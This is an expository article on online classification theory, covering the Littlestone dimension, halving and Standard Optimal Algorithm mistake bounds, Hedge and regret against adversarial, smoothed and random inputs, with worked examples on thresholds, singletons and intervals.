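# Littlestone dimension and online learning against worst-case, smoothed and stochastic adversaries

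## The online prediction game and its adversaries

In online classification, a learner labels inputs one at a time, each with 0 or 1, and finds out the correct label after every guess. There is no training period, so every wrong guess counts, starting with the first input. The main question is how few wrong guesses a learner can guarantee, and the answer depends largely on where the inputs come from. When the inputs are unrestricted, the exact number is given by the Littlestone dimension, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone. When they are independent random draws, the number depends instead on the VC dimension, and many more sets of labeling rules become learnable. Much recent work concerns cases between these two.

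### A few rounds with thresholds

In each round of the game in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), the learner receives an input x, answers 0 or 1, and then finds out whether the answer was right, which reveals the true label y. The game lasts T rounds.

The learner knows a hypothesis class H, a set of labelling rules used as the standard of comparison. Thresholds on ordered points are a convenient test class. Each threshold gives 1 to every point up to and including some cut and 0 to every point after it. The points 1 to 8 have nine thresholds, with cuts from 0 (which gives 0 everywhere) to 8.

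Suppose that one of the nine thresholds produces all the labels, and that the learner predicts by majority vote over the version space, which is the set of thresholds that agree with every label so far. It predicts 0 in a tie.

| Round | Cuts still possible | Input | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 (mistake) |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
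| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

Only cut 3 remains after round 4, so the learner cannot make another mistake. A list of nine cuts allows at most three mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the list and a fourth would leave it empty.

Play of this kind is called realizable, meaning that some rule in H fits all the labels. A mistake bound is a number of errors that the learner never exceeds on any realizable sequence of any length. The majority learner on these eight points has a mistake bound of 3, and the same halving argument gives a bound of log₂ N for any finite class of N rules.

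### Where the mistake count came from

The halving argument predates the term "online learning" and goes back to *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972). Karlis Podnieks describes it with tapes in a Russian paper, *Прогнозирование следующего значения функции* ("Predicting the next value of a function", 1981). Each of n tapes carries the values of one function, and another tape carries the first m values of one of these functions. The task is to predict value m+1, and the majority strategy errs at most log₂ n times. For an infinite list of functions, Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, states that some strategy predicts the n-th function with at most log₂ n errors.

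Online learning also grew out of work on learning from queries. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner that proposes a complete rule and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong. Her methods have to work whichever counterexample comes back. Majority voting again needs only about log₂ N proposals, and she credited Barzdiņš and Freivald with the more general result. A counterexample to the learner's current rule is an input on which it would have made a mistake, and Littlestone used this to convert between query learners and online learners.

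Littlestone called his own mistake-counting model essentially the same as the Latvian one. But the tape problem presents its inputs in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, so only the function is unknown. In his version the inputs are unknown too, since "the selection and ordering can be done by an adversary". His proofs assume nothing about which examples appear or when, so his bounds hold even if an opponent who wants the learner to fail picks each one. As he pointed out, this also means nobody can tell how early the mistakes will come. In the game above, an adversary could show the point 8 a million times before showing the point 4, and the learner would still have most of its mistakes ahead of it.

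### Labels that fit no rule

Real labels seldom fit a simple rule perfectly. In agnostic play they may be arbitrary, and no cap on mistakes can survive that. As Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, observes, an adversary can ask the same question in every round, wait for the answer and declare the opposite correct. So the theory grades the learner against H instead. Regret is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule in H in hindsight:

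regret = Σ |pₜ − yₜ| − min over h in H of Σ |h(xₜ) − yₜ|

Here pₜ is the prediction in round t, and both sums run over all T rounds. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its error rate approaches that of the best rule.

If the point 6 in round 2 of the table had label 1 instead, the version space would be empty after two rounds, because no threshold labels 4 as 0 and 6 as 1. The majority learner would then have no thresholds left to take a majority over. If it kept answering 0, it would make four mistakes. Cut 3 would make one mistake, on the point 6, and no threshold would do better, so the regret would be 3.

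Low regret is impossible for any learner whose predictions an adversary can foresee. The standard example, which the literature credits to Thomas Cover, needs only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". The adversary returns the opposite of each prediction, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two labels appears in at least half of the rounds, so the rule that always predicts it makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the regret is at least T/2. The same bound holds for thresholds, since an adversary can present a single point repeatedly. A cut before that point acts there as "always 0", and a cut after it acts as "always 1".

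The learner can escape this problem by tossing a coin to choose its answer, provided the adversary must commit to yₜ before seeing the result. The prediction pₜ is then the probability of answering 1, and |pₜ − yₜ| is the probability of a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz explains that this restricts the adversary very little, since it may still know the learner's whole strategy, the current pₜ and every earlier coin toss, but not the current toss.

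Randomness can avoid at most half of a learner's mistakes. Rounding each pₜ to the nearer label gives a deterministic learner, and whenever it errs, the randomised learner had at least an even chance of erring. The rounded learner therefore makes at most twice as many mistakes as the randomised one makes in expectation. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that although randomness gains only a factor of two, sublinear regret is impossible without it. In Cover's game, that factor is the difference between T mistakes for a deterministic learner and T/2 for a randomised one.

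Cover also worked out how well a randomised learner can do against his two rules. (*Publications of Thomas M. Cover*, his own list, dates the conference paper to 1966, though most authors cite it as 1965.) Some regret is unavoidable. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, while the better of the two constant rules makes about 0.4√T fewer because it benefits from any imbalance in the tosses. For 100 rounds, *On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998) calculates that some strategy's expected number of mistakes is never more than 5 above the better rule's, and that for every strategy there is a sequence on which it is at least 3 above.

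When the learner randomizes, the timing of the adversary's choices matters. An oblivious adversary fixes all its choices before play starts, while an adaptive adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past coin tosses. The two are equally strong against a deterministic learner, because an oblivious adversary that knows the algorithm can compute every prediction in advance.

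### Hedge

In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) present Hedge, a general method for any finite set of N predictors. They introduce it with the example of a gambler who lets his friends bet for him and divides his stake on each race among them according to how well they have done. Hedge generalises the weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth.

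Every predictor starts with weight 1. In each round the learner answers 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight on predictors that answer 1. It then multiplies the weight of each predictor that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. A predictor's weight shrinks exponentially with its number of mistakes but never reaches zero, so one label cannot eliminate all the remaining predictors the way it did for the majority learner.

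Expected regret is at most √((T ln N)/2). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this in half a page by tracking the total weight, which starts at N.

1. If the best predictor makes M mistakes, its own weight at the end is e^(−ηM), and the total cannot be smaller than that.
2. Let qₜ be the share of weight on predictors that err in round t. This is also the learner's chance of a mistake. The round multiplies the total by 1 − qₜ(1 − e^(−η)), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηqₜ + η²/8).
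3. Let Q be the sum of all the qₜ, the learner's expected number of mistakes. Multiplying the T factors together gives e^(−ηM) ≤ N e^(−ηQ + η²T/8).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side equal to √((T ln N)/2).

The argument works however the adversary picks the labels, as long as it picks each one before that round's coin toss, so the bound holds against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. Freund and Schapire's original bound, √(2T ln N) + ln N when nothing is known about the best predictor's record, is a little over twice as large. The learner has to know T to set η, but Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz point out in *Agnostic Online Learning* that a standard trick removes this need. The learner guesses a horizon and restarts with double the guess whenever play continues past it.

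Hedge is so useful because its regret bound depends on the number of predictors only through a logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 186 with a thousand predictors and at most 263 with a million.

### Covers and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many thresholds on a continuous line, so a regret bound that depends on ln N is useless. The learner can instead run Hedge on a cover, which is a finite subset of H that contains, for every rule in H, a rule that disagrees with it on little probability mass.

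Suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep only the 100 thresholds with cuts at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Every threshold lies within 0.005 of one of these near-copies and disagrees with it on at most 0.5% of inputs. Over 10,000 rounds that adds about 50 mistakes, and Hedge on 100 rules adds at most 152, for a total near 202. The total would be 607 with ten cuts, 191 with a thousand and 215 with ten thousand, so beyond some point adding rules increases the Hedge term by more than it reduces the approximation error. These totals are for a comparison rule fixed in advance. The best rule in hindsight depends on the inputs and may differ from its near-copy somewhat more often. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state the same trade-off as a theorem for a stricter kind of cover, whose near-copies must stay close on every possible sequence.

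The cover's accuracy depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. If an adversary could place every input between 0.005 and 0.015, all 100 rules would agree on every label, while H would still contain thresholds that split that interval at any point.

How many rules a cover needs depends on the richness of the class. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d = 1. A single point can get either label, depending on whether the cut is before or after it. With two points, no threshold can give 0 to the left one and 1 to the right one, because a threshold that gives 1 to a point gives 1 to everything on its left.

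A class H is learnable from independent random samples if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. The gap between the learner's error rate and that of the best rule in H then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of samples.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the size of a cover using a theorem of David Haussler's. It implies that, for any fixed list of inputs, e(d+1)(2e/ε)^d rules are enough so that every rule in the class agrees with one of them on all but a share ε of the inputs. For thresholds at ε = 0.005, this bound is about 5,900, far more than the 100 rules picked by hand, but it is finite and the same for every class with d = 1.

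### The adversaries in order of strength

An adversary is stronger when it has more freedom to choose. The ranking below is rough in two places, because the second adversary is restricted in its choice of labels while the later ones are restricted in their choice of inputs, and because the sixth can use inputs that are unlikely under any smooth distribution.

1. The adversary picks every input and every label as it pleases.
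2. The adversary picks every input as it pleases, but some rule in H has to fit all the labels.
3. In each round the adversary picks a distribution from a family fixed beforehand, and chance draws the input from it.
4. The adversary may pick only σ-smooth distributions, which give any set at most 1/σ times its mass under a fixed reference distribution, the base measure, and the learner does not know that measure, as in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024).
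5. The adversary faces the same smoothness limit, and the learner knows the base measure.
6. The adversary has to reveal all the inputs before the first round, or take them from a random process that the learner can simulate.
7. The adversary has no say over the inputs, which are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

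## Unrestricted inputs with consistent labels

Suppose the adversary may pick any inputs, but some rule in H has to fit all the labels. Littlestone worked out how many mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in this game. The size of H gives a first estimate, and a kind of binary tree gives the exact number.

### Halving and its bound

Majority voting over the version space, which Littlestone calls the halving algorithm, makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The bound still holds if the learner removes rules from the version space only after a mistake.

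For some classes the bound is far too high. A singleton is a rule that gives 1 to one point and 0 to every other point. On 2²⁰ points, about a million, there are 2²⁰ singletons, so the bound is 20, but halving makes at most one mistake. While three or more singletons remain, most of them give 0 to any input, so the learner predicts 0. It errs only if the true rule labels the input 1, and then only that rule is left. If two singletons remain, the label of any input on which they differ shows which one is right.

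A label of 1 leaves only one consistent rule, so the learner makes no further mistakes, while a label of 0 removes just one rule out of a million. To force many mistakes, the adversary needs inputs where it can force more mistakes after either label.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

A mistake tree is a binary tree that represents the adversary's options. Each branching point holds an input, with the left branch for label 0 and the right branch for label 1, so each path from the root to a leaf is a list of labelled inputs. H shatters the tree if, for every such path, some rule in H gives all the labels on it. A tree is complete if all its root-to-leaf paths have the same length, which is its depth.

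The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete mistake tree that H shatters. A class with a single rule has L = 0, and by convention the empty class has L = −1. A class of two or more singletons has L = 1, because a label of 1 at the root leaves only one rule, so the tree cannot continue on that side.

L always lies between the VC dimension and the halving bound:

d ≤ L ≤ log₂|H|

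For the left-hand inequality, suppose H can label d points in every possible way. We can put the first point at the root of a tree, the second at both nodes on the next level, and so on. Every path then fits some rule, so H shatters a complete tree of depth d. For the right-hand inequality, suppose H shatters a complete tree of depth L. The paths to any two different leaves diverge at some input, which is labeled 0 on one path and 1 on the other, so no single rule can fit both. The tree has 2^L leaves, so H must contain at least 2^L rules.

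Calculations mostly use a recursion. Given a version space V and an input x, let V₀ be the rules in V that give x the label 0, and V₁ the rules that give it the label 1. A tree with x at its root consists of a tree for V₀ on the left and a tree for V₁ on the right, and its complete part can only be as deep as the shallower of the two. Whenever V has at least two rules,

L(V) = max over x of [1 + min(L(V₀), L(V₁))]

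### Why the answer is exactly L

The adversary can force L mistakes on any deterministic learner by walking down a shattered tree of depth L. It presents the input at the root, waits for the prediction and declares the opposite label correct. It then follows the branch for that label and presents the next input. After j mistakes, the rules consistent with the labels so far shatter the remaining subtree, which is complete and has depth L − j. After L rounds the adversary reaches a leaf, and the learner has made L mistakes. Because H shatters the original tree, some rule in H fits every label the adversary has given, as the game requires.

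The other half needs a learner that makes at most L mistakes. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) keeps the same version space as halving but compares V₀ and V₁ by their Littlestone dimensions instead of their sizes. It predicts the label whose set has the larger dimension, or 0 if the dimensions are equal.

Suppose the version space V has dimension k when the input x arrives. If V₀ and V₁ both had dimension k, each would shatter a tree of depth k. Joining the two trees under a new root x would give a tree of depth k + 1 that V shatters, which contradicts V having dimension k. So at least one of the two sets has dimension at most k − 1. SOA predicts the label whose set has the larger dimension, so if it is wrong, the remaining set has dimension at most k − 1.

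Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the version space by at least 1. Correct predictions never raise it, since a subset of V cannot shatter a deeper tree than V can. The dimension starts at L, and when it reaches 0 only the true rule remains, so the learner makes at most L mistakes.

Together, the two halves of the theorem show that L is exactly the optimal number of mistakes. In a game of T rounds, the optimum is the smaller of T and L (Chase and Mehalel, 2026, *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*). L is the number of mistakes still to come when both sides play optimally, which is why SOA predicts the label that, if correct, would leave more of them.

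Littlestone restricted his results to finite classes. Ben-David and colleagues stated the definition and the algorithm for any class, and showed that SOA makes at most L mistakes whenever L is finite. The argument does not depend on the number of rules. For singletons on the real line, log₂|H| is infinite, so the halving bound is useless, but L is 1, so SOA makes at most one mistake. However, SOA has to compute the dimension of two sets of rules in every round, which can be very hard.

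### Eight thresholds on seven points

The points 1 to 7 have eight thresholds, with cuts from 0 to 7. Since log₂ 8 = 3, no learner needs to make more than three mistakes. A complete tree of depth 3 shows that the adversary can force all three. Its root is 4, followed by 2 after a label of 0 and by 6 after a label of 1. The points 1 and 3 are below 2, and 5 and 7 are below 6. Each of the eight leaves fits exactly one cut. For example, the labels 0, 1, 0 for the points 4, 2 and 3 leave only cut 2.

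SOA breaks every tie with 0, so an adversary that follows the tree takes the right-hand branch each time.

| Round | Cuts still possible | L | Input | L if label is 0 | L if label is 1 | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 3 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

Only cut 7 remains, and it assigns 1 to every point, which matches all three labels. A learner that broke ties the other way would have received the opposite labels and ended at cut 0, also after three mistakes.

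The adversary's best opening is the point 4, because it is the only point that splits the eight cuts into two groups of four. L = 2 requires at least four cuts, so any other opening leaves L at most 1 after one of the two labels. For example, if the adversary starts with the point 3, a label of 0 leaves three cuts with L = 1 and a label of 1 leaves five cuts with L = 2, so SOA predicts 1. If the label is 0, the learner has made one mistake and can make only one more. If the label is 1, the learner has made no mistake and can make at most two. Either way, the learner makes at most two mistakes in total.

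The same reasoning gives L = ⌊log₂ c⌋ for any number c of thresholds, where the brackets mean rounding down, because an input splits c consecutive cuts into two runs, the smaller of which has at most c/2 cuts. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit this value to Wolfgang Maass and György Turán. A million thresholds have L = 19, and doubling their number adds one mistake, while the VC dimension stays at 1. On the real line, L is infinite because the adversary can always find a point between two others.

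### Where majority voting falls short

Halving is optimal for thresholds because its bound and L round down to the same number. Littlestone built a class of nine rules on eight points, a₁ to a₈, for which Halving is not optimal. The rules f₁ to f₅ are singletons, and each fᵢ gives 1 only to aᵢ. The rules f₆ to f₉ all give 1 to a₆ and 0 to a₁ through a₅. They cover all four combinations of labels on a₇ and a₈, and f₉ gives 1 to both.

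Against halving, the adversary presents a₆, a₇ and a₈ in that order.

| Round | Rules still possible | Input | Rules giving 0 | Rules giving 1 | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ to f₉ | a₆ | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 2 | f₆ to f₉ | a₇ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 3 | f₈ and f₉ | a₈ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

Another way of breaking ties would not help, since the adversary could simply choose a different rule from the last four.

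SOA predicts 1 in the first round because the four rules that give 1 to a₆ have L = 2, while the five singletons, though more numerous, have L = 1. If the label is 0, SOA has made one mistake and can make at most one more. If the label is 1, SOA was right and can make at most two mistakes in later rounds.

The adversary cannot force more mistakes by starting with a different input. Only f₈ and f₉ give 1 to a₇, only f₇ and f₉ give 1 to a₈, and each pair has L = 1. At each of the points a₁ to a₅, only one rule gives 1. So every input has at least one label that leaves L ≤ 1, and the whole class has L = 2. Halving went wrong because it gave more weight to five rules that were easy to tell apart than to four that were not.

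### Exact values for intervals

The exact value of L is known for few classes other than thresholds. Daga and Ramu found it for intervals, where each rule gives 1 to a run of consecutive points and 0 to the rest, or gives 0 everywhere. Earlier work had shown only that L for intervals grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points.

Learning an interval resembles learning two thresholds, one for each end. A simple learner predicts 0 until it sees a point labeled 1, then runs a binary search for each end. On the points 1 to 7, this learner can make five mistakes. The adversary first presents 4 and labels it 1, so the learner's prediction of 0 is wrong. The left end is now somewhere from 1 to 4 and the right end somewhere from 4 to 7. This leaves two separate threshold problems with four options each, and the adversary can force two mistakes in each.

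The optimum is four mistakes. Seven points have 29 interval rules, and since 29 is less than 2⁵, L is at most 4. The adversary can force four mistakes by presenting the point 4 with label 1 and then forcing two mistakes at each end of the interval, even if the learner gets the point 4 right. An optimal learner predicts 1 for the point 4 even before it has seen a positive label. If the label is 0, the learner has made one mistake, but only 13 rules remain, which allow at most three more.

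Majority voting also predicts 1 there, because 16 of the 29 intervals contain the point 4. But on five points it can make four mistakes, although L is 3. Eight of the 16 intervals contain the point 2, so it breaks the tie by predicting 0. If the label is 1, the left end is 1 or 2 and the right end is anywhere from 2 to 5. The adversary can then force one more mistake on the left end and two more on the right.

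Daga and Ramu give L for m points as the largest d with P(d) ≤ m + 1, where P is this sequence:

| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(d) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |

From d = 5 on, each term is twice the one two places before it. For seven points, m + 1 = 8 lies between P(4) = 7 and P(5) = 10, so L = 4. Once m + 1 is large enough, doubling it adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end. From three points upwards, L equals 2 log₂(m + 1) minus an amount that oscillates between about 1.6 and 2.6.

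One of their two proofs turns the game into cutting up a rod of length m + 1. Each point the adversary presents cuts a piece into lengths u and v. If the label is 1, the learner faces two threshold problems with u and v options, on which the adversary can force ⌊log₂ u⌋ + ⌊log₂ v⌋ further mistakes. If the label is 0, both pieces stay in play and the adversary can cut either of them next. To force d mistakes, the adversary needs d successive cuts for which ⌊log₂ u⌋ + ⌊log₂ v⌋ is at least d − 1, d − 2, …, 0, so that it can reach d mistakes with either label at every step.

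Take d = 4. Six points give a rod of length 7, and the adversary can cut it as follows:

1. It cuts 7 into 4 and 3, which is worth 3.
2. It cuts the 4 into 2 and 2, which is worth 2.
3. It cuts the 3 into 1 and 2, which is worth 1.
4. It cuts a 2 into 1 and 1, which is worth 0.

With five points the rod has length 6, and the plan fails. The only first cut worth 3 splits the rod into 2 and 4, and the only second cut worth 2 splits the 4 into 2 and 2. All the pieces then have length 2, and cutting one is worth 0, but the third cut has to be worth 1. So L is 4 for six points and 3 for five.

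In the worst case, the wait-then-search learner makes at most one more mistake than the optimal learner. It makes that extra mistake for 50,847 of the domain sizes below 100,000, or about half. Worst-case counts are also a poor guide to typical performance. Daga and Ramu ran both learners on 4,095 points with a randomly chosen interval and a random order of inputs. Over 300 trials, the wait-then-search learner averaged 8.04 mistakes and the optimal learner 10.96, although their worst cases are 23 and 22. Predicting 1 early protects a learner against an adversary, but on random streams it usually causes more mistakes than it prevents.

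Their method extends to rules made of up to j separate intervals, which have up to 2j ends. Once m + 1 is at least 4j + 1, doubling m + 1 adds exactly 2j mistakes.

Daga and Ramu also checked the formulas for single intervals and unions of intervals, for every m, in the proof assistant Lean 4. The formal proof defines L by the recursion above and shows that this agrees with the definition by mistake trees. It does not include the theorem that links L to mistakes or the comparison with the wait-then-search learner. They gave an ordinary proof of the comparison and checked it by running the learner against every possible adversary on up to ten points.

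### What a randomised learner gains

The adversary cannot contradict every answer of a learner that tosses coins, because it has to commit to the label before the toss. Instead, it can walk down a mistake tree and pick each branch with a fair coin. If the learner answers 1 with probability p, its chance of a mistake is p when the label is 0 and 1 − p when the label is 1, which averages to one half for any p. On a complete tree of depth L, the learner therefore makes L/2 mistakes in expectation. At least one path has an expected number of mistakes no lower than this average, so some fixed sequence also forces at least L/2 expected mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues concluded from this that randomising does not help much when some rule fits all the labels.

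L/2 is only a lower bound, and the adversary can often do better with a lopsided tree. Yuval Filmus, Steve Hanneke, Idan Mehalel and Shay Moran, in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, found the exact optimum by allowing trees whose paths differ in length. For a shattered tree, let E be the expected length of a random walk from the root to a leaf that goes left or right with equal probability at each input. The randomised Littlestone dimension, RL, is half the supremum of E over all shattered trees. They proved that RL equals the smallest expected number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee. They also showed that in any game of more than 2·RL rounds, the adversary can force RL expected mistakes, up to a lower-order term.

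The smallest interesting case is three thresholds on the points 1 and 2, with cuts 0, 1 and 2 and L = 1. Suppose the adversary puts the point 1 at the root. A label of 0 leaves only cut 0, so the path ends after one step. A label of 1 leaves cuts 1 and 2, so the path ends after a second step, at the point 2. A random walk takes one or two steps with equal probability, so E = 1.5. Starting with the point 2 gives the mirror image of this tree. RL is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, compared with L/2 = 0.5 and L = 1.

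The learner that achieves 0.75 predicts label 1 for the point 1 with probability ¾. If the label is 0, it errs with probability ¾ and has nothing left to learn. If the label is 1, it errs with probability ¼ and then tosses a fair coin to predict the label of the point 2, which adds ½ to the expected number of mistakes. The expected total is ¾ in both cases.

This balance is the general method. Like L, RL obeys a recursion, with the average of the two sides in place of the smaller one:

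RL(V) = max over x of ½ [1 + RL(V₀) + RL(V₁)]

The optimal learner predicts 1 with probability p = ½ [1 + RL(V₁) − RL(V₀)]. If the label is 0, its expected number of mistakes is p in this round and at most RL(V₀) in later rounds. If the label is 1, these become 1 − p and at most RL(V₁). This choice of p makes the two sums equal, and by the recursion neither exceeds RL(V). Applying the argument in every round bounds the expected number of mistakes over the whole game by RL(H). If RL(V₀) and RL(V₁) differ by more than 1, the formula gives a value outside [0, 1], and the learner predicts the label y with the larger RL(V_y).

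Applied to thresholds, the recursion gives the following values.

| Number of thresholds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic mistake bound (L) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best expected number of mistakes (RL) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.5 |

For eight thresholds, randomising halves the number of mistakes, from 3 to 1.5. The reduction is smaller when the number of thresholds is between two powers of 2, because L stays constant there while RL rises linearly. Daga and Ramu proved that this pattern holds for any number of thresholds.

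For singletons, randomising saves almost no mistakes. Any input separates the one singleton that labels it 1 from the n − 1 that label it 0, so the recursion gives RL = 1 − 2^(1−n). With four singletons, RL is already 0.875, compared with L = 1.

Intervals behave like thresholds at large sizes. On seven points, RL is about 2.37 and L is 4. On 4,095 points, RL is between 11.37 and 12 and L is 22. Waiting for a positive label is again a good strategy. Daga and Ramu show that a learner that predicts 0 until the first positive label, and then runs a randomised search for each end of the interval, makes at most 0.64 more expected mistakes than the optimum at every size.

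### Learners confined to H

SOA chooses a label for each input separately, so its predictions need not form a rule in H. With three or more singletons left, for example, it predicts 0 everywhere, which no singleton does. Some applications don't allow this, such as those where the rules in H are the only actions a player can take. A proper learner has to commit to a rule from H in each round before it sees the input.

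For thresholds, the restriction does not increase the worst-case number of mistakes. As the input moves to the right, fewer of the remaining cuts label it 1 and more label it 0. SOA's predictions therefore switch from 1 to 0 at a single place and form a threshold.

For singletons on an infinite domain, however, the adversary can make any deterministic learner under this restriction err in every round, although L = 1. Whichever singleton the learner commits to, the adversary presents that singleton's point and labels it 0.

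Chase and Mehalel proved that a randomised proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to the order of L log T for every class, where T is the length of the game, and that for some classes no proper learner does better. The best earlier bound, from 2022, was of the order of L log⁶ T.

Singletons again show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 1,086 singletons, and the adversary labels every point 0. A learner that picks uniformly from all the singletons errs with probability 1/1,086 in each round, for a total of about 9.2 expected mistakes. If it picks only from the singletons that still fit the labels, its chance of error rises from 1/1,086 to 1/2 as the list shrinks, for a total of about 6.6. SOA would make at most one mistake. Chase and Mehalel show that no mixture of the two strategies avoids a total of order log T.

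Their upper bound comes from imitating SOA. If some probability distribution over the version space agrees with SOA's prediction on every input with high probability, the learner draws its rule from that distribution. Otherwise, they prove that a fairly small number of subsets with lower Littlestone dimension cover the whole version space. The learner does not know which subset contains the true rule, so it uses Hedge to combine learners that each assume a different one. Each split lowers the dimension, so there are at most L splits.

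## Unrestricted inputs with arbitrary labels

The strongest adversary chooses every input and label freely, so the learner can only aim for low regret. The best possible regret again depends on L, growing in proportion to √(LT). Ben-David and colleagues proved this up to a logarithmic factor in 2009, and another group removed the factor in 2021.

### Copies of SOA with built-in reversals

For a finite class H, Hedge guarantees regret of at most √((T ln|H|)/2). For an infinite class, Hedge needs a finite list of predictors. A fixed cover fails against unrestricted inputs, so Ben-David and colleagues used predictors that adapt to the inputs as they arrive.

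Each predictor is a copy of SOA with a list of at most L rounds. In every round, the copy computes SOA's prediction from its own version space. It gives the opposite answer if the round is on its list, and SOA's answer otherwise. It then updates its version space as if its answer were the true label. The copy never uses the real labels, so they can be arbitrary.

For any rule h in H and any sequence of inputs, one of these copies gives the same answers as h in every round. If SOA ran on the same inputs with h supplying the labels, it would make at most L mistakes, because h fits those labels. The copy we need is the one whose list consists of exactly the rounds in which SOA would make those mistakes. It starts with the same version space as SOA in that run. In each round it reverses SOA's answer exactly when SOA disagrees with h, so it gives h's answer and its version space stays the same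 as in that run.

Suppose the class is the eight thresholds on the points 1 to 7, h is cut 5, and the first three inputs are 4, 6 and 5.

| Round | Cuts still possible | Input | SOA's prediction | Label under cut 5 | Reversal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Only cut 5 remains, so the copy with the list {1, 3} matches cut 5 in every round. If the inputs had been 3, 6, 4 and 5, SOA would have erred only in round 4, and the copy with the list {4} would have matched cut 5. The learner doesn't need to know which copy matches, since Hedge competes with all of them.

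### Counting the copies

There is one copy for every way of choosing at most L of the T rounds. Their number N is the sum of the binomial coefficients "T choose j" for j from 0 to L, which is at most (eT/L)^L when T is at least L. Hedge on all the copies therefore has

regret ≤ √(½ · L T ln(eT/L))

Ben-David and colleagues mostly use the simpler count T^L, which is one too small when L = 1 because there are then T + 1 copies. Their main bound is √(½ · T · min{ln|H|, L ln T}), where the minimum comes from choosing whether to run Hedge on the rules themselves or on the copies.

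For eight thresholds and 1,000 rounds, ln|H| is about 2.08, which gives a bound of about 32. With L = 3, L ln T is about 20.7, which gives a bound of about 102. The smaller bound applies. The second is much larger because it uses 166,667,501 copies to match only eight rules.

With a finite set of thresholds, the copies can help only in games of a few rounds. For c thresholds, ln c is less than (L + 1) ln 2, which is at most L ln T once T is 4 or more. The copies help when H is much larger than L suggests. A class of 2²⁰ singletons has L = 1, and over 1,000 rounds Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 83 when run on the rules and at most 59 when run on the 1,001 copies. For singletons on the whole real line, the bound for the copies is still 59, while the bound for the rules is infinite.

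### A lower bound from coin tosses

No learner can guarantee regret below √(LT/8). The proof combines Cover's coin-tossing argument with a complete mistake tree of depth L that H shatters. For simplicity, we assume that T = kL for some integer k.

1. The adversary presents the input at the root k times in a row and tosses a fair coin for each label.
2. It follows the branch for whichever label came up more often, and presents the next input k times in the same way. After L blocks it reaches a leaf.
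3. Every label is a fair coin toss, so the learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation, whatever its method.
4. Since H shatters the tree, some rule gives the majority label in every block. It errs only on the minority labels.
5. In k fair tosses, the minority label falls short of k/2 by at least √(k/8) on average, by a standard estimate called Khinchine's inequality. Over L blocks, the rule therefore makes at least L√(k/8) = √(LT/8) fewer mistakes than the learner.

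Some fixed sequence also forces at least this much, by the averaging argument used for random walks down a mistake tree, so an oblivious adversary is enough.

With eight thresholds and 999 rounds, each block has 333 rounds. Suppose point 4 gets 175 ones and 158 zeros, so the adversary moves on to point 6. Point 6 gets 160 ones and 173 zeros, so the adversary moves on to point 5, which gets 174 ones and 159 zeros. Cut 5 agrees with all three majorities and makes 158 + 160 + 159 = 477 mistakes. The learner makes 499.5 mistakes in expectation, so its regret is 22.5. This is typical, since the true average is close to 22. The formula √(LT/8) gives only about 19 because Khinchine's inequality is slightly loose for long blocks. The best possible regret for this class over 1,000 rounds therefore lies between about 22 and 32.

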